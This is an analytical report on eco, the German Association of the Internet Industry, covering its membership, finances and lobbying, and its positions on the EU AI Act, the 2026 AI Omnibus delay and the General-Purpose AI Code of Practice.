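# eco, the German Association of the Internet Industry, on the EU AI Act

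## What eco is and what the AI Act requires

eco – Verband der Internetwirtschaft is a German industry association for companies that do business on or through the internet. It has existed since 1995 and has offices in Cologne, Berlin and Brussels. When the European Commission set out its first plans for regulating artificial intelligence in a White Paper in 2020, eco commented on them. It has since commented on the law that grew out of them: Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, the AI Act, which sets duties according to the risk that an AI system poses.

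eco does not oppose the Act as such. In a three-page list of core demands on AI policy from September 2025, eco (2025) called it an important contribution to the EU's digital single market. Its complaints concern how the law works in practice, above all whether companies can tell what they have to do and whether authorities across Europe will apply the text in the same way.

### Members, money and leadership

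eco usually gives its size as about 1,000 member companies. The exact number is somewhat lower. Germany's Lobbyregister is the public register in which organisations declare their lobbying of the federal parliament (the Bundestag) and the federal government, and eco's number there is R002737. According to the Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026), eco had 918 members on 18 June 2026, all of them companies or other organisations. They include telecommunications firms, internet access providers, hardware and software suppliers, and businesses that offer content and services online. Some develop AI and others mainly buy it, so a rule that moves work from the developer to the user can help one eco member and burden another.

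The register entry gives the number of eco's members but not their names. LobbyControl, a campaign group that monitors lobbying, includes eco in its *lobby network of the top 20 companies*. This points to a connection with big business, but it does not measure anyone's influence inside the association. Companies also tend to belong to several such groups. One company's own entry in the Lobbyregister lists eco alongside AmCham Germany, the digital association Bitkom and business forums close to the SPD, the CDU and the Greens.

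Membership fees brought in €1.96 million of eco's €4.42 million revenue in 2025, according to *Finances*, a chapter of the annual report that eco (2026) published in May. That is an average of roughly €2,100 for each of its 918 members, though the average doesn't show how much the largest members contribute. Another €1.15 million came from the Certified Senders Alliance, eco's certification scheme for companies that send bulk email. Membership fee income fell by 3.6% because the 38 companies that joined did not make up for earlier cancellations.

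A further €971,857 came from funded projects, but eco declared in the Lobbyregister that it had received no public grants above €10,000 that year. The finance chapter does not name the projects' funders. The chapter and the declaration can both be correct only if the project money does not count as a public grant under the register's definition.

eco also owns DE-CIX, the company that runs the large internet exchange in Frankfurt, where network operators hand traffic directly to one another. That gives the association a commercial stake in networks and data centres, two subjects that recur in its demands on AI.

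Oliver Süme chairs eco's board. The general assembly confirmed him, Klaus Landefeld, Norbert Pohlmann and Felix Höger on 29 August 2025 (eco, 2025). It also elected a fifth member, Silke Kanes, to be responsible for software that companies rent over the internet. Süme was still chair in July 2026, according to eco's *Oliver Süme Confirmed as a Member of the IRZ Board of Trustees* (2026). Philipp Ehmann leads the Berlin office and the team for politics, law and regulation.

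### How eco reaches a position and puts it forward

Members discuss legal and political questions in the Law and Regulations Competence Group. According to eco's *Law & Regulations*, the association also uses the group to coordinate content and prepare its position papers. In 2025, the group held two in-person meetings with a video link, and online sessions on single topics. The AI Act was among its main European subjects that year. eco describes discussion and coordination but no vote, so a position paper shows what the association was willing to sign, but not how many members wanted each point.

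eco publishes a lot for a small team. Its *Legislative Processes & Focus Topics* counts 58 position papers in 2025, on subjects from data retention to gambling. For that year, eco reported to the Lobbyregister that it spent between €790,001 and €800,000 on lobbying, about 18% of its total costs, and had the equivalent of 5.07 full-time staff working on it. These figures cover all 46 legislative projects in the entry, so they do not show what eco spent on AI. They also do not measure its work in Brussels, because the register concerns only the Bundestag and the federal government.

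One of the 46 projects concerns the implementation of the AI Act. The Lobbyregister's *Umsetzung der EU KI-Verordnung (AI Act)* (2026) lists seven papers for this project, dated from 10 May 2024 to 14 October 2025. eco sent all seven to the Bundestag and six also to federal ministries. From June 2025 the receiving ministry was the new Federal Ministry for Digital Transformation and Government Modernisation, which eco had advocated creating. In the project description, eco asks for room to innovate, equal conditions of competition in Europe and uniform application of the law. The European Parliament had already approved the Act by the date of the first paper, so this part of the register covers eco's effort to influence how Germany applies the law, not its earlier effort to influence the text.

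Several related projects also concern AI: personal data in AI models, product liability, and the Commission's planned Cloud and AI Development Act, which is meant to encourage investment in computing infrastructure. Lobbying can enter the public record long after it happens. eco sent its paper on the planned act to the Bundestag and the digital ministry on 5 June 2025, but the Lobbyregister's *Details zu Stellungnahme/Gutachten SG2606220054* (2026) gives 29 June 2026 as the date eco supplied it.

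Besides publishing papers, eco has a seat in the working group that drafts a code of practice on labelling AI-generated content, according to its *Political Representation*. The group drafts the code for the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises general-purpose models and some AI systems. eco also sits on two bodies attached to the Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's Federal Network Agency, one for broadband expansion and one for the EU's law on online platforms. It therefore had working contacts with the agency it wanted at the centre of German AI supervision.

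### The AI Act in outline

Much of the Act's design comes from European product safety law. A company's duties depend mainly on what the AI system is for and on the company's role. The *provider* develops an AI system or model and puts it on the market, while the *deployer* uses a system in its own work. For example, a software firm that sells a program for ranking job applicants is the provider, and an employer who runs the program is the deployer. The provider has most of the duties, but the employer must also do some things, such as follow the instructions for use and assign competent people to oversee the results.

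| Part of the Act | Examples | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | Social scoring; systems that manipulate people and cause them significant harm | Nobody may sell or use them in the EU |
| High-risk systems | Recruitment, credit scoring and border control (Annex III); safety components of regulated products such as lifts or toys (Annex I) | Providers must manage risks, check data quality, keep technical documentation, allow for human oversight and assess conformity before sale |
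| Transparency duties | Chatbots, deepfakes and other synthetic content | People must be able to learn that they are dealing with a machine or with artificial content |
| General-purpose models | Large language models that other companies build into their products | Providers must document the model, inform the companies that build on it and have a copyright policy; the most capable models carry extra safety duties |

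Most AI systems, a spam filter for example, fall under none of these headings and carry few or no specific duties.

Much of the law's text on high-risk systems is general. For instance, it requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy without giving a number. *Harmonised standards*, which are European technical standards that the standards organisations write at the Commission's request, are supposed to supply the detail. A company that follows one is presumed to meet the matching legal requirement. Following a standard is voluntary, but a company without one has to work out for itself what the law requires and then convince an authority that it is right. This is why eco wants the standards finished before the parts of the Act that rely on them take effect.

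The Act also provides for *regulatory sandboxes*, supervised settings in which companies test AI systems with guidance from an authority. Small firms can find out early whether their product has a legal problem, and the authority can see new technology before it reaches the market. eco has urged the German government to introduce sandboxes quickly.

The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, a year and a half before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The draft sorted systems by intended use, which suited a recruitment tool but not a language model that can write poems, code and legal letters. The member states agreed their negotiating position in December 2022. The European Parliament adopted its position in June 2023 and added duties for what were then called foundation models. These duties became one of the hardest points of the final negotiations. In November 2023 Germany, France and Italy argued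 against strict rules for the models themselves and favoured codes of conduct. In December 2023 the negotiators agreed on basic duties for all general-purpose models and further duties for those with systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale risks from the most capable models.

Parliament approved the result in March 2024 and the member states in May. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties were to apply in stages. Three later texts matter for eco's demands. The voluntary Code of Practice of July 2025 covers general-purpose models, the AI Omnibus of July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems, and the KI-MIG, a German act of 2026, organises enforcement.

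### eco's own AI projects and studies

eco also takes part in AI projects. The publicly funded Service-Meister project developed AI tools for technical service, such as the maintenance of industrial machines, with medium-sized companies in mind. More recently eco has worked as a subcontractor on Learn2RAG, which according to eco investigates how small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) can make better use of large language models. The "RAG" in the name stands for retrieval-augmented generation: the software first looks up relevant passages in a company's own documents and then gives them to the model along with the question. Projects of this kind bring eco into contact with firms that use AI without building the underlying models, which is the group it most often invokes when it asks for simpler rules.

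eco also runs a campaign with Microsoft called "AI Future Tech". According to eco's *Association Communications*, its second phase in 2025 included a website, video reports, podcasts and a conference in Berlin, and aimed to present practical uses of AI and their importance for Germany's competitiveness. Microsoft supplies AI services and has an obvious interest in both the campaign's message and the rules on AI. Readers should therefore not treat eco's general case for AI adoption as disinterested, though the partnership does not prove that Microsoft steers eco's legal positions.

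The same caution applies to eco's economic studies. In 2019, the association worked with the consultancy Arthur D. Little on a study of AI in the German economy, and the two later produced *The Internet industry in Germany 2025–2030*. According to eco, its communications team substantially drove the concept and marketing of the newer study, which generated more than 400 media clippings. A sponsor that uses a forecast for advocacy has a reason to prefer optimistic assumptions, though that does not make the forecast wrong.

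eco's policy papers rely on forecasts too. The opening of eco's *Position Paper on the Call for Evidence for an “Apply AI Strategy”* (2025) contains an estimate that extensive use of AI could raise the EU's gross domestic product by up to 13.5% by 2030. It also puts the share of companies already using AI at 13.5%; the two percentages are identical but measure unrelated things. The paper gives neither a baseline nor a method for the growth figure. Estimates like this start from an assumption, namely that companies adopt AI widely and gain a certain amount from it, and then add up the results. They can indicate how much might be at stake if the assumption holds. They cannot show how much of the gain the AI Act puts at risk, because that would require a comparison between Europe with the Act and Europe without it.

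### What eco wants besides regulation

The Apply AI Strategy was the Commission's plan to get more businesses and public bodies to use AI. eco commented on it in June 2025, while it was still in preparation, and welcomed it as a "paradigm shift" from regulating AI to promoting it. eco mainly objected to the plan's focus on strategically important industries. It wanted support for the whole economy, including services, and gave medical diagnostics, risk assessment and customer advice as examples.

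According to the paper, smaller firms often do not know where AI would help them, cannot find specialists to install it, and have no legal department to check whether they may use it. eco proposed advisory services with worked examples for each sector, possibly through the EU's existing network of European Digital Innovation Hubs, and more clarity on where the AI Act overlaps with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It also said that no funding programme can succeed unless companies first digitise their own data. This weakens the argument that regulation is what holds Europe back, because a firm whose records are still on paper would gain little from a lighter AI Act.

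The two papers differ slightly on funding. In June eco asked for funding programmes open to all sectors. In September it asked the German government to introduce tax advantages for AI investment and combine existing support schemes, as part of a renewed national AI strategy. In both papers eco calls for training, because AI will gradually change many jobs. In June it also asked for AI lessons in schools, more professorships and simpler immigration rules for specialists, arguing that Europe cannot train enough of them by itself.

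Infrastructure takes up more room in the September demands. eco wants a dedicated data centre strategy, competitive electricity prices, faster building permits, and fast, reliable network connections between companies, cloud services and users. It also wants public and private bodies to cooperate on German and European AI models. AI needs computing power and networks, so the infrastructure demands have a sound technical basis, but meeting them would also bring business to eco's members and to DE-CIX.

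In both papers, eco treats the state as a customer for AI as well as a regulator. It argues that public administrations, like small firms, have been slow to adopt AI because they lack specialists and are unsure about data protection and security. The association wants the EU institutions to adopt AI first and publish what they learn. If authorities then bought more specialised AI systems, European SMEs would have a dependable first market for products that fit European conditions.

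## Which AI uses count as high-risk or banned, and when the rules apply

eco at first argued against having a separate law on AI at all. The association's reply to the Commission's White Paper, eco's *Position Paper on the White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), advised against blanket regulation in advance. eco wanted authorities to enforce existing laws such as the GDPR, and lawmakers to deal with particular dangers through the rules of each sector. Once the Commission had published a draft in 2021, eco accepted that there would be an AI law and concentrated on its reach and timetable.

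### The high-risk list

eco's main objection in 2020 concerned scope. It expected the rules to reach almost every program that processes data with an algorithm, and therefore most software already in use. It also thought the Commission had set the bar for high-risk AI very low, because the White Paper named whole sectors, such as healthcare, energy and transport. This criticism went too far. The Commission had proposed two conditions that had to be met together, a risky sector and a risky use within it, and gave a hospital's appointment system as an example of software that would normally fall outside.

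eco also argued that a harmless program can become critical when somebody builds it into a larger system or uses it in a particular setting. It took this as a reason for sector rules. But it is equally a reason to classify AI by its use, which is what the Commission did a year later.

In its *Position Paper on the Commission's Proposal for a Regulation* (2021), eco supported the draft's risk-based approach and called the new classification clearer. It asked for narrower fields in Annex III, the list of high-risk uses, and wanted the Commission to leave out non-critical functions of AI in regulated products, for instance in farming. It also objected to the rules on human oversight, under which a person must be able to override or stop a system, arguing that they would hinder large-scale automated decisions. However, much of the purpose of oversight is to let a person intervene when a system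 makes a mistake, such as wrongly refusing someone a loan.

BEUC, the European consumer organisation, thought the same list too short. Its *Regulating AI to Protect the Consumer* (2021) called for adding systems that set insurance premiums or collect debts. BEUC also wanted basic duties of fairness, transparency and non-discrimination for every AI system, including virtual assistants and connected toys. It argued that a fixed list would fit poorly with uses not yet developed. eco wanted companies to be able to tell in advance whether the strict rules apply to them. A list gives them more certainty than a general duty of fairness does, but it protects people only from the risks its drafters thought of.

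By July 2023, the European Parliament had proposed that a system in one of the listed areas should count as high-risk only if it also posed a significant risk. eco (2023) supported this, but found terms such as "health" and "environment" too abstract for developers to assess. It made the same complaint about Parliament's plan to make providers consider equal opportunities and the rule of law in their risk management. The complaint is more convincing for the rule of law than for health or equal opportunities. Makers of toys and medical devices have long assessed health risks under EU law, and a firm that sells recruitment software can check whether equally qualified men and women get different scores. It is much less clear how that firm would measure its product's effect on the rule of law.

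eco also opposed Parliament's plan to put the recommender systems of very large social media platforms on the list. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, these companies already had to assess and reduce the risks of such systems and publish their main parameters. The final Act left recommender systems off the list. It also kept a version of the extra test, in Article 6(3), which refers to health, safety and fundamental rights but not to the environment. A system in an Annex III area can escape the high-risk rules if, for example, it performs only a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a human decision. Software that merely converts CVs into a common format might qualify. A system that profiles people never does.

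Two years later, when the Commission was preparing guidelines on the classification, eco (2025) called Annex III comprehensive and basically sufficient. Its position had changed less than this suggests, because the question was now whether to make the list longer. eco opposed that and asked instead for a clear account of the exceptions in Article 6(3). It also pointed to conflicts with other laws. For example, the AI Act requires representative training data, while the GDPR requires companies to collect as little personal data as possible.

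eco's 2021 request on product functions had a late success. In the AI Omnibus, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), lawmakers stated that AI used solely for convenience, performance optimisation or similar purposes is not a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. They also took machinery out of the direct reach of the high-risk rules. The Commission must now write equivalent requirements into the EU's machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. eco's chairman Oliver Süme had complained about double regulation of machinery in March 2026.

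### Where eco wants stricter law

eco has sided with digital-rights groups on biometric surveillance. In 2021, it supported the Commission's proposed ban on real-time identification in public and said the law should never force private operators, such as those of railway stations, to install the technology. In 2023, it welcomed Parliament's stricter version of the ban. It wanted any exceptions limited to individual cases and approved by a judge, and it opposed storing recordings. But it asked for an exemption for private uses, such as a facial recognition lock on a front door.

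European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of 45 non-governmental organisations, objected to exceptions because a camera that searches a crowd for one suspect has to scan everyone in it, so no such search is truly targeted. EDRi's *European Commission adoption consultation* (2021) also noted that the draft's exceptions relied on a list of crimes that included forging administrative documents and trafficking in endangered plants. EDRi wanted a ban covering every purpose, and BEUC wanted a ban without exceptions on private use of remote identification in public spaces.

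The final Act bans only real-time biometric identification for law enforcement in publicly accessible spaces. Police may still use it to look for certain victims and missing people, to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, and to find suspects in listed serious crimes. A court or independent authority must normally approve the use beforehand. In July 2025, eco called for a tighter ban to close loopholes, without specifying them. The AI Omnibus did not change the exceptions for police.

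eco took a narrower view of social scoring, the rating of people by their behaviour or personal characteristics. It supported a ban for governments, but in July 2023 it asked lawmakers to confine the ban to state actors. It feared that the wording might catch companies that check creditworthiness or sort customers for personalised offers. In September 2023, eco (2023) again called for a ban on surveillance and social scoring "by the government".

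Consumer and digital-rights groups saw private scoring as a gap in the Commission's draft. BEUC cited an Airbnb patent for a system that would judge customers' trustworthiness from their online data, and warned that it could shut some groups out of the holiday-home market. EDRi gave the example of platforms that offer customers different levels of service based on their scores. A person refused a flat or a service can suffer serious harm whether a ministry or a company did the scoring. This makes it hard to justify treating the two differently on grounds of fundamental rights, which were eco's reason for supporting the ban.

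Lawmakers extended the ban to private companies but attached conditions. A score is illegal if it leads to bad treatment in a context unrelated to the one the data came from, or to treatment that is unjustified or disproportionate. An ordinary credit check based on payment history normally meets neither condition and is instead classed as a high-risk use under Annex III. The conditions addressed much of eco's concern, though lawmakers did not grant the business exemption it had requested.

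BEUC and eco also disagreed about the ban on manipulative AI. In 2021, eco agreed with the aim but asked how anyone could prove psychological harm without a medical examination, or disprove that a system was likely to cause it. BEUC wanted to add economic harm and make companies prove they had complied. The Act's final wording covers any significant harm that a system causes or is reasonably likely to cause, so economic harm can count, but the Act does not reverse the burden of proof.

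The AI Omnibus gave companies relief but also added to the list of bans. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has prohibited AI systems for generating child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban can also apply to a general image generator if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider has not taken reasonable safety measures. eco's March 2026 paper on the Omnibus contains no position on the subject.

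### The delay in the AI Omnibus

Under the original Act, the duties for Annex III systems would have started on 2 August 2026 and those for AI in regulated products (Annex I) a year later. By late 2025 the harmonised standards were behind schedule, and several member states had been slow to appoint their authorities. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed that the duties start six months after it confirmed that standards or other adequate support existed for Annex III systems, and twelve months after for Annex I systems. They would start no later than 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively.

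eco's *On the Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament* (2026), published on 2 March, welcomed the link but called for transition periods of up to 24 months. The association argued that companies need the time to set up risk management, documentation and conformity assessment, especially where they keep changing their systems. It offered no figures on how long this takes. Standards certainly matter for the technical detail, but the duties themselves had been public since 2024, and a company can appoint responsible staff and start documenting its system without a finished standard.

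eco's view of the alternatives to standards had changed too. In 2021, it wanted to delete the Commission's power to write "common specifications", technical rules that can stand in for missing standards. It warned of "state-governed" AI and trusted industry to produce the standards. Five years later, with the standards late, it welcomed a timetable that depended on standards, common specifications and guidance.

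The association also wanted the same delay for general-purpose AI models. It argued that companies can offer many of these models on their own or build them into high-risk systems, so different dates for similar duties create uncertainty and discourage investment. But the duties for models had applied since August 2025, so eco was asking lawmakers to suspend rules already in force. Applying the model rules first also has a practical benefit, because a company that builds a recruitment tool on someone else's language model needs information from the model's provider before it can document its own product.

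The responsible European Parliament committees voted on their position on the AI Omnibus on 18 March. In eco's *AI Omnibus Must Be the Starting Point for Genuine Relief* (2026), Süme called the result a step forward but said Parliament had weakened important relief. He again asked for long and uniform transition periods for all AI systems.

The final regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the Annex III duties would have started. Lawmakers dropped the link to standards and set fixed dates of 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I. These were the latest dates in the Commission's proposal, so companies have at least as much time as they would have had under it. Lawmakers did not move the duties for general-purpose models.

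### An example: software that ranks job applicants

Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants. Recruitment is on the Annex III list, and the software profiles people, so the exceptions in Article 6(3) do not apply. Suppose also that the Commission confirms on 1 January 2027 that the standards are ready.

| Version of the rules | Start of the high-risk duties | Time between confirmation and start |
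|---|---|---|
| Original AI Act | 2 August 2026 | None; the duties start five months earlier |
| Commission's proposal | 1 July 2027 | Six months |
| eco's request, with the full 24 months | 1 January 2029 | 24 months |
| AI Omnibus as adopted | 2 December 2027 | Eleven months |

The date for eco's request assumes that no latest date cuts the 24-month period short, but eco did not say in its paper whether a latest date should remain. Even if the Commission had confirmed the standards on the day eco published its paper, 24 months would have run until March 2028, three months past the proposed latest date for Annex III. The full period could therefore have applied to the recruitment tool only if lawmakers had moved or removed that date. Removing it would have left the duties without a certain start date.

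If the company puts its software on the market before 2 December 2027, the high-risk duties apply only once it significantly changes the design, and it can keep selling the unchanged version after that date. Software makers revise their products often, so many will eventually lose this exemption, but each postponement of the date lets more products qualify for it. Systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if nobody changes them.

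Another reason to oppose the delay is that job applicants have to wait longer for human oversight, checked data and technical documentation. Data protection and anti-discrimination law protect them in the meantime, but in 2021 BEUC described consumers' right to contest automated decisions as very limited. An applicant who suspects discrimination will also find it harder to prove if the provider never had to document how the system works.

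The Commission did not prepare a full impact assessment for its proposal because it considered the changes technical. It estimated that the whole package would save €297 million to €433 million. It expected no change in the effect on fundamental rights, because the proposal did not alter which systems the Act regulates or what it requires of them. However, the savings estimate does not account for what people lose when a protection starts 16 months late.

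The best argument for some delay is that companies and authorities would otherwise have had to apply general wording without the standards meant to explain it, and some countries would have had no working authority. Different interpretations across Europe would have helped neither companies nor applicants. This justifies a postponement, but not an open-ended one, because companies help to write the standards and would gain time if the work ran late. A fixed date removes that incentive, though it gives companies little time to adapt if the standards arrive only in autumn 2027.

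### eco's other requests on the Omnibus

**AI literacy.** Since February 2025, the Act had required companies that provide or use AI to ensure that their staff know enough about it. eco considered a blanket duty too rigid for small firms and supported the Commission's plan to make governments and the Commission responsible for promoting AI skills. The European Union kept a duty on companies but softened it. Companies must take measures to support their employees' AI literacy, but do not have to guarantee a particular level.

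From 2021, eco opposed a public register of high-risk systems. EDRi argued that year that a register lets individuals and civil society find out which systems are in use. The Commission later proposed to drop registration for systems that fall under the exceptions in Article 6(3), and eco agreed, citing paperwork and the risk of disclosing sensitive information. Lawmakers kept the requirement but shortened the form. Providers still have to state which exception they rely on, but no longer have to summarise their reasons in the register. They must keep a documented assessment, which authorities can request.

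A company usually needs data on ethnicity to check whether its AI system disadvantages an ethnic minority, but the GDPR protects such data especially strictly. The original Act allowed providers of high-risk systems to use sensitive data for this purpose. eco asked for the same permission for all AI systems, with safeguards such as pseudonymisation and short retention periods. The amended Act largely grants this request. Providers and deployers of other systems and models may now use sensitive data where strictly necessary to detect and correct serious bias. They must first establish that other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough, and they must delete the sensitive data once they have corrected the bias. The new article does not require them to look for bias.

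**Marking AI-generated text.** Providers of generative AI must mark their output in a form that machines can detect. One method for text is to steer the model's choice of words slightly, which leaves a statistical pattern that a detector can find. Rewriting the text can weaken the pattern, and a short passage may contain too little of it to detect. eco therefore wanted to defer the duty for text until reliable techniques exist. It also wanted to exempt computer code, because it feared that marking could cause faults or security problems. However, the Act does not prescribe watermarks, and it requires only what is technically feasible, taking account of costs and the type of content.

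Lawmakers granted neither the deferral nor the exemption for code. Systems that came onto the market from 2 August 2026 had to comply at once, and older ones by 2 December 2026. eco had moved some way on labelling. In 2021 it called the duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI redundant, because honest companies would do so anyway and dishonest ones would not. That argument would count against most consumer law. By September 2023 eco was calling for a dialogue on labelling.

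The GDPR requires some organisations to assess a system's data protection risks, and the AI Act requires certain deployers, including public bodies, to assess its effects on fundamental rights. eco wanted to let companies decide that the data protection assessment satisfies both requirements, provided it covers all the relevant risks. Its paper gives this choice to "providers", although the AI Act places the duty on deployers. The final text allows deployers to refer to the data protection assessment or copy parts of it, but they still have to complete the fundamental rights assessment.

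**Small mid-caps** are companies that have outgrown the EU definition of an SME but have fewer than 750 employees. Lawmakers gave them some of the relief that SMEs receive, which eco had supported. They can use a simplified form for technical documentation, and most of their fines now have a lower ceiling. The maximum fine for breaching the high-risk duties is normally €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small mid-caps it is whichever is lower, so a company with a turnover of €100 million risks at most €3 million. The lower ceiling does not apply to fines for banned practices. eco remarked that the need for so many exemptions showed how complex the law had become.

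**Sandboxes.** eco has supported sandboxes, where AI is tested under supervision, since 2021. In 2023 it asked for simple access to them. It also wanted personal data that companies had lawfully collected for other purposes to be reusable for every product in a sandbox, not only a select group. Its 2026 paper welcomed plans for an EU-level sandbox under the AI Office and suggested opening it to AI models as well as systems. The final regulation allows the AI Office to set up such a sandbox for systems under its supervision, with priority access for SMEs and small mid-caps, but does not extend it to models. It also gives member states until 2 August 2027 to have a national sandbox running, a year longer than the original Act.

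## Duties of companies that build general-purpose AI models

In July 2023, eco accepted that the AI Act might cover general-purpose AI models if the extra paperwork stayed small, but it opposed classifying them all as high-risk. The same language model can draft a birthday speech, sort job applications or explain how to break into a computer network. The association argued that the risk depends on the application and its setting, so the law should assess each application in its setting.

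eco's practical worry was that a general-purpose system could count as high-risk merely because someone could use it for a purpose listed in Annex III. Nearly every chatbot can rank job applicants if a user asks it to. eco wanted the strict duties to apply only where one could reasonably expect such a use and the system posed a high risk.

### Whether the danger lies in the model or in its use

AI researchers took the opposite view in a policy brief that year. According to Mozilla Foundation's *AI Experts Say GPAI Poses Serious Risk*, they argued that companies cannot effectively reduce these models' risks at the application level, and that developers should not be able to pass on responsibility with a standard disclaimer. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, one of the brief's lead authors, wanted the Act to treat the models themselves as high-risk.

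They argue that a firm that rents access to a model can filter questions and answers but usually cannot inspect the training data or retrain the model. If the model has learned a prejudice from its data, every product built on it may show the same prejudice. eco's argument works well for harms that depend on how the software is used, such as an employer unfairly rejecting an applicant. It works less well for a model that can help plan a cyberattack, because an attacker needs only access to the model.

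In November 2023, Italy, France and Germany proposed a compromise that suited eco. Their paper, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act*, called for "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Developers would have to publish a model card, a short description of a model's capabilities, limits and test results. There would be no sanctions at first, though lawmakers could add them later if developers repeatedly broke the codes.

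eco had called for codes of conduct in September. On 27 November it signed BSA's *Joint Industry Statement on the EU AI Act* (2023), in which six industry associations also opposed classing models as "high impact" by criteria with no clear link to the risk of the finished system. After the final negotiations, Oliver Süme said he particularly regretted that the three countries had failed to prevail against Parliament, according to eco (2023).

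Not all small technology firms agreed. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance wanted light rules for start-ups and medium-sized developers but an outside assessment for the largest models. In *Tiered based regulation of AI foundation models to support SME innovation*, the alliance warned that dominant developers would otherwise shift compliance work to the smaller companies that use their models.

Lawmakers chose binding duties in two tiers. Article 53 of the Act requires all providers of general-purpose models to keep documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of open-source models are exempt from most of the documentation duties unless the models pose systemic risk. For models with systemic risk, Article 55 adds duties on evaluation, risk reduction, incident reporting and cybersecurity. The Act presumes such risk when training took more than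 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. eco did not get the self-regulation it wanted, but lawmakers did not put the models in the high-risk class.

### eco's objections to the Code of Practice

The two articles leave open much of the detail, which the Code of Practice was meant to fill in. Independent experts wrote it in several rounds. The first draft dates from 14 November 2024 and the second from 19 December, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024). The third followed in March 2025, and eco responded to it on 28 March.

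In its *Position paper on the third draft of the General-Purpose AI Code* (2025), eco acknowledged that the text was simpler than the second draft. It praised the closer focus on "high-impact capabilities" and the new model card, whose word limits would help small firms judge how much to write. Its main complaint was that the experts had added duties that lawmakers never adopted. The association argued that the AI Act was a democratically agreed balance, so any additions should go through a legislative procedure.

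This is a fair test, but some of eco's examples fail it. eco questioned whether developers needed to describe a model's architecture to the companies building on it, but Annex XII of the Act already requires this, along with the type and origin of the training data. eco's objection to giving details of data categories and websites was stronger, because those details could reveal trade secrets. The final Code includes a form showing which information is for the AI Office, for national authorities and for companies building on the model. Developers hand over the information marked for the authorities only on request.

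eco also said that providers struggle to measure the electricity a model consumes in operation. The Act itself requires a known or estimated figure for the model's energy consumption. For operation, however, the final form requires a benchmarked amount of computation instead of a measurement of electricity, which removes much of the practical difficulty.

eco also wanted to delete the duty to keep the documentation for ten years, which it described as running from a model's shutdown. The final Code keeps the ten years but counts them from the day the model comes onto the market. Ten years is a long time for a technology in which models become obsolete within two or three. On the other hand, a short form costs little to store, and somebody investigating a harm may need it long after the developer has moved on.

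eco also objected that five working days was an impractical deadline for sending the AI Office an assessment of a company's safety framework, the document in which a developer describes how it finds and limits systemic risks. The final safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets the same period for submitting the framework and its updates. The five days begin only once the company has confirmed the document, so the company has already written it by then. On that reading, eco's objection is hard to follow.

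eco thought the definition of harmful manipulation too broad and wanted to deal with the problem in finished systems, because a model's developer cannot foresee every use. The final Code keeps manipulation among the risks that developers of systemic-risk models must always examine. It also requires a developer to consider, as far as reasonably foreseeable, the software into which others may build the model.

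The association had more reason to criticise the qualifications the draft expected of evaluation staff, such as a PhD, because a good security tester may not have one. The final Code still gives a PhD as an indication of expertise, but accepts equivalent research or engineering experience.

### Whether outside evaluation goes beyond the Act

eco's most important objection was to compulsory testing by outsiders. It feared for trade secrets and for the security of the models, and argued that developers have the necessary expertise and an interest of their own in reducing risks. It also pointed to Recital 114, which in its reading merely offers external testing as an option. Another signatory of the November 2023 statement had made a similar complaint about the second draft. According to CCIA's *EU’s GPAI Code* (2024), lawmakers had explicitly rejected mandatory third-party assessment during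 the negotiations.

eco's reading of the text is largely right. Article 55 requires providers to evaluate their models by state-of-the-art methods and to document adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. It does not mention outside evaluators. Recital 114 refers to testing "as appropriate, through internal or independent external testing", which a developer could read as a free choice. The AI Office could respond that internal testing alone is not appropriate for some models, but the recital does not establish a general duty to use outside evaluators.

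However, the Code does not amend the Act. A company may decline to sign it and show by other means that it meets Article 55, as Meta chose to do in July 2025, though William Fry's *EU Publishes Final Draft of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes proving the adequacy of alternative measures as "far from simple". eco's claim is therefore correct about the wording of the law but overstated if it means that every developer must hire an outside evaluator.

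In May 2025 eco supported another appeal against external audits, this time by a group of European associations (eco, *The Future of AI in Europe*, 2025). *European Union publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) notes that the drafters still kept the requirement, despite earlier discussions about dropping it. The encyclopaedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists two exemptions, one for a model that is "similarly safe" to another that already complies and one for a company that cannot find a qualified evaluator.

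Safety researchers favour outside evaluation because a developer that has spent heavily on a model has a strong reason to release it. The developer also chooses the tests, decides when a result is good enough and writes the report. Outsiders may try attacks that the developer's staff did not think of, and they have less to lose from a poor result. eco's point about self-interest applies to harm that would cost the developer money or embarrass it, but much of the damage from a cyberattack would fall on other people.

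Events in 2026 strengthened this argument. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had and how they had changed their risk assessment in response. Both companies have the in-house expertise that eco relied on. Uuk also describes an open letter in which three organisations and researchers including Stuart Russell complained that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results itself. The incidents make it difficult to treat a developer's own assessment as sufficient, though they do not prove that an outside evaluator would have prevented them.

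eco's concern about secrecy remains a real one, since a stolen model is itself a security risk. It is an argument for strict confidentiality and for testing on the developer's own premises. An outsider can probe a model's behaviour without taking a copy home.

### When fine-tuning makes a company a provider

Many companies fine-tune an existing model, which means training it further on their own data. eco feared that this would make a large number of ordinary businesses providers with duties of their own. It wanted fine-tuning generally not to count as providing a model, or at least a clear rule from the Commission.

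Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies a model generally becomes a provider only if the modification takes more than one third of the computing power used to train the original.

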